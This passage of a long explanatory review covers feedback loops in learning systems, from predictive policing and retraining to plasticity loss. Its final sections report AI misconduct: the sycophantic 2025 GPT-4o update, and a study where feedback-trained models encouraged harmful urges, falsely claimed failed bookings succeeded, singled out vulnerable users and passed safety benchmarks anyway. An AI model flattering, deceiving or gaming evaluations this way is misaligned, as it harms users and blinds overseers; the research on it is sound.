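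Real software gives more weight to recent crimes, which speeds up the runaway. To model this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing per round in their simulations. They used data from Oakland, California, where the two areas with the most recorded drug offences had 609 and 379. Survey-based estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 offences a day, so a fair split would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn sent nearly all of them there.

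Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the feedback. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split, which gives these shares of patrols for the area with more crime:

| Crime rates | Fair share | Discovered crime only | One-tenth weight on reports | Half weight on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
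| 3.69 and 2.82 a day | 56.7% | 100% | 77.6% | 59.9% |
| 3.69 and 2.36 a day | 61.0% | 100% | 85.5% | 65.9% |

As the paper stresses, reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but in these cases reports with half the weight reduce it to between one and five percentage points. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the paper itself considers doubtful.

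The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes, keeping each with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If the officer goes to A 90 per cent of the time, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes found there and 10 per cent of those found in B. The expected number of crimes added to the data from each area is then proportional to its true crime rate, and the split of patrols converges to the fair one. Survey statisticians apply the same principle when they give less weight to oversampled groups.

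The correction works on the input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol, the best-known commercial product, in 300 simulated years. The corrected predictions were still noisy but centred on the right values, whereas the uncorrected ones varied wildly from run to run.

Discarding data makes the software slow to recover from an extreme starting point. If the areas have equal crime rates, it keeps only 18 per cent of discoveries at a 90–10 split and 2 per cent at 99–1. The correction also relies on officers discovering crime at the true rate. If they make more arrests in one area for the same behaviour, the corrected software will learn that bias.

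### Evidence from police departments

The type of record also matters in practice. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), an early tool that modeled crime like earthquake aftershocks, the approach PredPol used, drew on incident reports and calls for service but not on arrests. Such a tool is probably closer to the right-hand columns of the table than to the complete runaway.

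Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small target areas, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the target areas on algorithm days, but the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

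The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) points out that two of the three authors founded PredPol. The trial is also a weak test for feedback. The algorithm's days and the analyst's days alternated within the same divisions, so any loop that built up in the crime records over several months would have affected both.

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used an accidental experiment in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes its PredPol system used. The software kept calculating the old target areas but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic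 incidents. The effects on arrests, both for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents, were worse for Black people than for white people.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. In the notation of the simple example, ε is negative for burglary, because patrols deter crimes whose records would have sent them back. It is positive for offences that officers record mainly when they are present. The police force in this study gave the software data mostly on serious crimes, which should have dampened the loop. A system trained on traffic stops or drug arrests would be much more likely to produce runaway feedback.

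The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that in Los Angeles PredPol directed the most patrol time to neighbourhoods that were disproportionately poor and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could bias already present in the reports. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, predictive software was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios.

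None of these studies followed a deployed system long enough to measure the loop directly, and it may now be too late to do so. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded, and vendors now build prediction into broader products that are harder to inspect.

### Choosing among past models

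The convergence theorem requires the data to respond only weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among the models the learner has produced so far.

Their result needs only an algorithm whose static regret grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds. Such regret guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the current model, so they also hold when a population responds to the model. The learner's average loss over the T rounds therefore exceeds that of any fixed model on the same data by at most the regret divided by T, apart from sampling noise that averages out. If the operator then picks one of the T models at random for each use, the data from those rounds are typical of the data this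 mixture produces. The mixture is therefore stable to within regret/T, however the population responds. For gradient descent on convex losses, with steps that shrink as 1/√t, this gap falls as 1/√T.

The random draw matters because averaging the parameters of past models into one new model is a different method, and the earlier stability proof for averaging still required ε to be below μ/L.

In the case with a jump at ½, retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes gives the predictions 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which converge to ½. Here ½ is also the performatively optimal prediction.

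Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps to explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway feedback, because the theorem assumes a bounded range of models. With m = 1 and ε = 1.5 again, and θ restricted to between −10 and 10, retraining from zero pushes θ up to 10, where the data average 16. The model is stable there because 10 is the closest permitted value to 16, but it is wrong by 6. At θ = −2, it would have matched its data exactly. Sending every patrol to one area is stable in the same sense if officers record crime only where they go.

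### Stable signals and language models

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps to a single model and asks what it learns when its own influence is strong. The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which is m in the simple example. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge in the direction of this signal, however large a positive ε is. With a penalty of ρθ² added to the squared error, the update becomes

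θ ← (m + εθ)/(1 + ρ),

which converges whenever |ε| is below 1 + ρ.

Suppose a platform predicts watch time for two videos with m = 1 and m = 2, and ε is 3 for both. It initially ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 5 for the first and 0 for the second. Plain retraining changes the predictions to 16 and 2, then 49 and 8, and the worse video stays ahead forever. With ρ = 6, the predictions become 2.29 and 0.29, then 1.12 and 0.41, then 0.62 and 0.46, then 0.41 and 0.48, so the better video is ahead after four retrainings. The predictions settle at 0.25 and 0.5, which is far below the actual watch times of 1.75 and 3.5 at that point, but they rank the videos correctly.

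If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale the vector of predictions to a fixed length after each retraining. This works for any positive ε, but more slowly as ε grows. The error is measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal. When the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, this error falls by at least 10 per cent per round.

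The ranking is safe only if the model influences all items about equally. With ρ = 6, let ε be 5 for the first video and 0 for the second. The predictions then settle at 0.5 and 0.29, so the first video ranks higher even though it is worse, because it benefits more from exposure. Hardt's analysis of unequal effects allows for this, but the paper's broader claim that retraining settles on quality does not hold in such cases. The results also require data on every kind of item in every round. Patrol records don't meet this requirement, because they contain no discovered crime from areas without patrols.

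Hardt also gives a way to find the stable point without waiting for convergence. In the runaway case with ε = 1.5, the first three models are 0, 1 and 2.5. The second change is 1.5 times the first, and this ratio is ε. The first update starts from 0, so it gives m = 1. The operator can then calculate the stable point of −2 directly. This calculation fails if m or ε changes between rounds.

For language models, the stable signal is text written by people. Suppose each new model trains on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the new model reproduces the mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the error relative to human text by the synthetic share. If 90 per cent of the text is synthetic, about a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 rounds. The error still tends to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided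 that the shares add up to infinity. Starting from the second round, a fresh share of 1/t in round t removes all the error in the limit, but a share of 1/t² leaves half of it.

Developers often keep old data and add to it. Hardt proves that the model still converges, but much more slowly, if each round adds fixed amounts of human and synthetic text. If a tenth of each addition is human text, the error falls roughly as t^(−0.1), so reducing it tenfold takes on the order of 10 billion rounds. As with the urn, the pool of old records grows until new ones hardly change it.

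These theorems describe ideal training, and Hardt reports no experiments. They leave out the sampling errors behind model collapse, the degradation that researchers have observed when models train repeatedly on generated text. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words. If it is absent, a model fitted exactly to that sample would never produce it, and neither would the model's successors if they trained only on its output. Fresh human text can bring the word back, which is consistent with studies cited by Hardt in which real data stabilised repeated training. Agents that train on records of their own actions face a related problem.

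### Value learning

In reinforcement learning, the training target can depend on the learner's parameters even if the world doesn't respond to them. Many methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total future reward the learner can expect from there. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount λ between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for one state towards the immediate reward plus λ times the estimate for the next state. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping.

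Take two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, so that a single parameter determines both. The first state leads to the second, after which the episode ends, and there is no reward anywhere. Both true values are therefore zero. If the learner updates only the first state, its target is 2λw and the update is

w ← w + η(2λw − w) = (1 + η(2λ − 1))w.

For λ above ½, w grows without bound from any starting value except zero. With λ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, it doubles about every nine updates. This is the earlier feedback example with m = 0 and ε = 2λ. Each update moves w toward the target, but moves the target further in the same direction. A smaller step size again slows the growth without stopping it.

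Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. Its elements are parameters shared between states, bootstrapping, and training on states in different proportions from those in which the learner's own behaviour visits them. Most remedies remove or weaken one element, and they have different costs:

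| Remedy | Effect on w for λ = 0.9, η = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Update both states once per episode | falls by 35% per episode | limits learning from other agents' data or old records |
| Use the rewards actually received as the target | falls by 10% per update | the learner must wait for the outcome, and targets are noisier |
| Store a separate value for each state | no shared w, so no explosion | impractical with very many states |
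| Follow the full gradient of the squared error, including w's effect on the target | falls by 6.4% per update | often slow, and can give wrong values when transitions are random |
| Hold the target fixed for a time, then refresh it | grows by up to 80% per refresh | slows the growth without stopping it |

The first remedy works because the second state's target is zero, so an update there lowers w more than an update to the first state raises it. With λ = 0.9 and small steps, w shrinks as long as more than about one update in six goes to the second state. Gradient temporal-difference methods instead keep a second set of parameters to correct the update, which makes them stable with linear estimates even when the learner trains on states in the wrong proportions.

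Holding the target fixed is common in deep reinforcement learning, although it fails in this example. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program refreshed its target only periodically and learned to play many of the games well, even though it had all three elements of the deadly triad, which can cause divergence but does not always do so.

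## Neural networks that stop being able to learn

A neural network can stop adapting even at a constant step size. It keeps updating, but learns less and less from new data, until a freshly initialised network would do better with the same training. This is called loss of plasticity. Psychologists described it in small networks around 2000, before modern deep learning.

Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting. A network that learns French and then German may get worse at French, which is forgetting. If it then has more trouble learning Portuguese than a new network would, it has lost plasticity. Either can happen without the other. Researchers measure plasticity by giving a network a fixed amount of training on an unfamiliar task, then comparing the result with that of a new network or of the same network at an earlier stage.

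A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. The weights make up θ, and backpropagation calculates the gradient for each weight by working backwards from the error at the output.

### Two thousand picture tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a test in which the tasks keep changing but don't get harder. They took 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and paired them up. The first task might be to tell cats from houses, and the second to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights from task to task, except those in the final layer, which were reset to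 zero.

The deep network reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it had lost much of this ability at every step size, and its accuracy was slightly above or below that of a linear model, which has no hidden layers and was trained from scratch on each task.

In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of object, adding five at a time while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

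The third test used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The algorithm also failed when the friction stayed the same. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Even with constant friction, the data changed as the robot learned, because walking differently made it collect different data.

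Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit,

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|),

which is low for units that hardly affect the next layer. From time to time the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Because of the zeros, the new unit does not disturb the network's predictions at first. They also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts each new unit from resetting for its first 100 or 1,000 updates, depending on the test. Resets are rare. In the 100-class test, a layer of 512 units lost one about every 200 updates.

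Continual backpropagation did best on the ImageNet pairs and removed the loss entirely in the 100-class test. Combined with L2 regularisation, it also kept the robot improving on the unchanging floor. L2 regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, much as leakage does in an adaptive controller.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results don't fully support this. On the ImageNet pairs, L2 regularisation alone, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

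### Why gradient descent cannot get out

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why a network that has lost plasticity doesn't recover just by training further. Two kinds of damage, duplicated units and frozen units, confine training to a smaller set of parameters.

Duplication needs only two units to demonstrate. Suppose a network receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units and two outputs. Each unit just passes on its weighted sum. The old task was to report the average of the readings at both outputs, and the network solved it by setting all eight weights to ½:

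unit 1 = unit 2 = ½x₁ + ½x₂

output 1 = output 2 = ½ × unit 1 + ½ × unit 2.

The new task is to report x₁ at the first output and x₂ at the second. Two units are enough, since each could carry one reading. But suppose the readings are 1 and 0. Both outputs are ½, so the first is ½ too low and the second ½ too high. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the output's error times the unit's value. The gradient for an incoming weight is the input times the sum of the errors passed back through the unit's outgoing weights, and here those errors cancel.

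| Weight | Gradient for unit 1 | Gradient for unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | −¼ | −¼ |
| To output 2 | +¼ | +¼ |
| From x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| From x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are the same because the units have the same value and the same weights. The units therefore stay identical after any number of updates on any readings. Only four of the eight weights can then vary independently, and the two units together carry a single number. If the readings vary independently around zero by equal amounts, the network can do no better than keep outputting the average. The noise from training on one example at a time doesn't help, because it pushes both units in the same direction.

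Freezing depends on the function that a unit applies to its sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's sum is x − 5 and its input x is always between 0 and 1, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights don't change the output, so their gradient is zero. The gradient for its outgoing weights is also zero, because it contains the unit's output as a factor. The unit can recover only if its inputs change enough to make the sum positive.

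Joudaki and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot leave either state, for networks with any arrangement of connections. The result for duplicates also covers momentum and Adam, if Adam's running averages start out equal for the duplicated units. To test this result, they trained a network, widened it with duplicate units and continued training. The wide network behaved like the narrow one under both Adam and plain gradient descent.

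However, even a tiny difference between duplicate units can grow until they separate. In the two-unit example, suppose one unit's weights favour x₁ by 0.001 and the other's favour x₂ by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1 and readings of variance 1, the difference grows by about 10 per cent a step, and the units learn their separate roles in about 75 steps. If the initial difference is one billionth, they take about 220. In the widened networks, adding random noise of 1 per cent of the gradient's size for a single step was enough to start separating the duplicates, although image-recognition transformers made little progress. Real networks contain near-duplicates rather than exact ones, so the theorem describes an extreme case of what is usually a slowdown.

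The paper also argues that networks approach these states because training on a fixed task compresses their internal features into a few directions, which helps on that task but makes units more alike. When the researchers trained four types of network on 40 image tasks in sequence, dead or duplicated units became more common as training accuracy fell. This fits the theory but does not show whether the change in units caused the fall in accuracy or the reverse.

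The two groups disagree about normalisation, which rescales the sums entering the units to keep them moderate. Joudaki and colleagues found that it helped prevent freezing and duplication, though it could not undo existing duplicates. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation, along with Adam, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Abrupt changes and gradual ones

Most of these tests switch tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) examined how much of the loss in learning ability comes from that abruptness. In one test, a four-layer network with 256 units per layer memorised random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, and the labels changed from task to task. When they changed abruptly, the network's training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks.

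In the gradual version, the old labels faded until every digit was equally likely, then the new labels faded in. When each change took 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With two steps it declined, but less than with one. The same pattern appeared in a small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers, with gradual changes made by mixing examples from the old and new tasks in changing proportions.

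Their theoretical explanation resembles the account of tracking on a parabola. Gradient descent can stay inside a bowl-shaped valley in the loss if the valley moves a little at a time. But the proof assumes that each change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, which leaves the lowest loss in the valley unchanged and ensures that a good solution is always nearby. The label experiment may also have a simpler explanation, since training on equal probabilities halfway through each change could itself erase some of what the network learned from the old task.

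Liu and Mou suggest that existing benchmarks may exaggerate the problem. This seems right for random labels, which share nothing from one task to the next. But the problem doesn't disappear when tasks change gradually, since their main experiment on digits still showed a small loss after task 35.

### Larger models and steady data

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a more realistic test, using text, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-style models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables. The models read 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with fresh text, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on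 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser at each change of language, so outdated running averages could not have caused the results.

At first, practice with other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made Vietnamese harder. The two smallest models began to get worse immediately after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before this turning point fits

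T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. In tokens, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Onset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion tokens | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

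Larger models remain able to learn for longer, but not in proportion to their size. Part of the difference may come from the step size η, which was three times as large for the smallest model as for the largest.

Onset here is only the point at which Vietnamese stops getting easier to learn. The benefit up to then was small, at 0.5 per cent for a 53-million-parameter model and just over 1.5 per cent for the largest. The 27-million-parameter model should have reached onset after about 90 billion tokens, but it still learned Vietnamese better than after its first cycle until it had trained on 320 billion.

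The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so abrupt changes are not necessary for the loss. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages changed. Liu and Mou's results would suggest this delay, but the comparison is uneven because the starting point was the model after 5 billion tokens in one case and after a full cycle of 40 billion in the other.

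Together, the two studies suggest that long training reduces a network's ability to learn even without abrupt change, and that abrupt change makes the loss faster and more severe. The measured damage ranged from total collapse on random labels to changes of a few per cent on real text.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from larger models. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its initial training. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results fit their formula.

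The mechanism may be different, though. Springer and colleagues trained small models and found that the same change to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. These models are easily disrupted, unlike frozen units, which do not change at all. The lower scores therefore come partly from forgetting during fine-tuning.

### Missing warning signs

The language experiments suggest that frozen or duplicated units are not the whole explanation, so engineers probably could not tell when to intervene by counting them. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which deteriorated much more, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The average size of the weights was no better a guide, since it fell for twelve cycles in one model that was losing plasticity.

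Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that other common measures can also mislead. Rank, for example, counts how many independent directions a network's features cover. In their counterexample, the features cover n − 2 of n possible directions, but the new task lies entirely in the two missing ones. With n = 100, the network has a seemingly healthy rank of 98 but learns nothing, while a sufficiently wide random network would remove nearly all the error in one step. The paper proposes a measure based on the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task. This measure ranked networks more reliably in two small benchmarks, but it requires labelled data from the new task, so it cannot be used to predict trouble with unseen tasks.

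### Comparing the remedies

No study has tested all the remedies on the same tasks, and their success varies with the type of network:

| Remedy | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | ImageNet pairs; random labels with an 18-layer network | random labels with a four-layer network; the small language model; the robot, whose weights became too small for it to commit to good behaviour |
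| Shrink and Perturb: L2 plus small random changes to all weights | ImageNet pairs; the small language model | only partly effective on 100 classes; erratic on random image labels |
| Continual backpropagation | ImageNet pairs; 100 classes; the robot, with L2 added | sensitive to its settings on the robot without L2 |
| ReDO: periodic resetting of inactive units | partly effective on random image labels | the small language model |
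| Gradual transitions | random labels; ciphers | slight loss on digits; someone must have data from both tasks |
| Larger models | delay the onset in language models | benefit grows more slowly than size |

Resetting units can also help a network that has already deteriorated. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network with plain gradient descent on half of a stream of 5 million examples, and its error rose. When they switched to continual backpropagation, the error fell again. But ReDO's failure on the language model suggests that resetting inactive units may do little for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their smoother activation functions rarely make a unit completely inactive.

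For language models, the best-supported remedy so far is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different decay settings and then fine-tuned them. The best results after fine-tuning came from settings above the usual 0.1: 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for one trained on 140. Stronger decay made the 140-token model slightly worse before fine-tuning but better afterward, so selecting for the lowest initial loss would have favored the less adaptable model. The study did not follow models through repeated changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used 0.1 throughout and did not test whether stronger decay would have delayed the onset of plasticity loss.

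### Harm and corrective training

Loss of plasticity could become a safety problem if developers discovered harmful behaviour and the model no longer responded to training against it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a system can keep its skills while losing the ability to be corrected, and that ordinary behavioural tests would miss the change. Their experiment uses a small classification problem with artificial data. After extended training, the same corrective step improved accuracy by 0.0044 instead of 0.0050. This difference is less than a fifth of the spread they report for either figure, and the correction did not involve harmful behaviour.

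In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on a language model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and in a second series reversed the order. At regular intervals, they checked its answers to eight harmless questions on other subjects. The model could change in both directions when the safe and risky answers in the training data were similar in length. In the initial experiments, the safe answers were much longer, and the model seemed to have lost plasticity because further risky advice no longer affected it once it had returned to safe behaviour.

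This is weak evidence that correction keeps working. The series had only three phases, while loss of plasticity can take dozens or thousands of tasks to appear. Training also kept the original weights frozen and changed only a small set of added ones, so damage had little chance to build up in the network itself.

Han and colleagues come closest to linking plasticity with safety training. They fine-tuned their models on 20,000 general instructions and between 300 and 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 100 malicious requests. Stronger weight decay during initial training also improved these scores. This shows that a model's initial training can affect how well it learns from safety training, but not that a model gradually loses this ability as it continues to learn.

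No experiment has yet shown that loss of plasticity makes a model produce harmful outputs or stop responding to corrective training. It could also either help or harm safety, since a network that learns poorly should be harder to corrupt as well as to correct. Researchers could adapt the Vietnamese test to measure the effect. At intervals during a long training run, they would give a copy of the model the same course of safety training and measure how many harmful answers remained.

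## A chatbot tuned on its users' approval

A model that learns easily can still learn the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. People who tried it in tests liked it, but in general use it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

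OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with details of training and testing. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

ChatGPT's parameters don't change while people use it. OpenAI retrains the model from time to time and releases the new version, as it had done five times since launching GPT-4o a year earlier. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

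The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and did not describe the primary signal or say how the signals were weighted.

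It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for years but apparently never used them this way. But OpenAI's first account describes ratings as a routine part of shaping the model. Perhaps they had played a smaller or less direct role until April.

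### How a small weight changes the winner

The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted average. Suppose a user plans to resign tomorrow and sell home-made candles. A frank answer suggests testing the market first, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The scores below are invented, and the weight on approval comes out of the weight on the primary signal:

| Answer | Primary signal | Approval | Total, weight 0 | Total, weight 0.2 | Total, weight 0.3 |
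|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Flattering | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Flattering, with details from memory | 7 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The flattering answer overtakes the frank one once approval has more than a quarter of the weight. If the model can use memory to personalize its praise, that threshold drops to a sixth. At a weight of 0.2, neither the new reward nor the memory feature alone changes which answer wins, but together they do, so testing one change at a time would miss the effect.

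Training can turn a lead as small as 0.2 points into a large change in behaviour. Developers commonly add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of training then multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by e^(lead/τ). If τ = 0.2 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model flatters in 0.7 per cent of cases with no weight on approval, and in 73 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and the memory feature.

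An experiment in a live product shows the same trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, placing no, moderate or heavy weight on the predicted chance that a user would react with a "Love" emoji. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts. Users left more Love reactions as the weight rose, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye.

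### Tests that measured the same thing

OpenAI's automatic evaluations and A/B test of the April update generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because users liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

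The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred a candidate version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts conflict on what the testers said, but in both, favourable user data outweighed their doubts.

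Late on Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery without altering θ. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the April changes probably made an existing tendency worse.

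### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how far such training could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models, which rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the updated model.

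They built four kinds of conversation in which harmful answers could earn good ratings:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | support for a harmful urge | encourage it, even when it involved violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | no mention of the failure | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
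| Advice on a risky choice | the user taking the risk and enjoying it | leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | agreement | agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

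At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most users reward sound advice, while a minority still rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. User profiles described this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the group was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

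Even a small minority of vulnerable users can make it worthwhile for the model to treat them differently. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 point for a vulnerable user and lowers it by 1 point for anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable 2 per cent would raise it by 0.02. To gain from this, the model needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, so that a user with the cue is more likely than not to be vulnerable. The explicit profiles provided such a cue. The selection of training examples also helped, since the 2 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users could make up as much as about a third of the top sixteenth.

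The cue need not relate to gullibility. When the only cue was whether users liked red or blue, the model learned to target the vulnerable group faster than before. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify vulnerable users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

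Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to add standard safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the added examples, those tests had detected little of the harm, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

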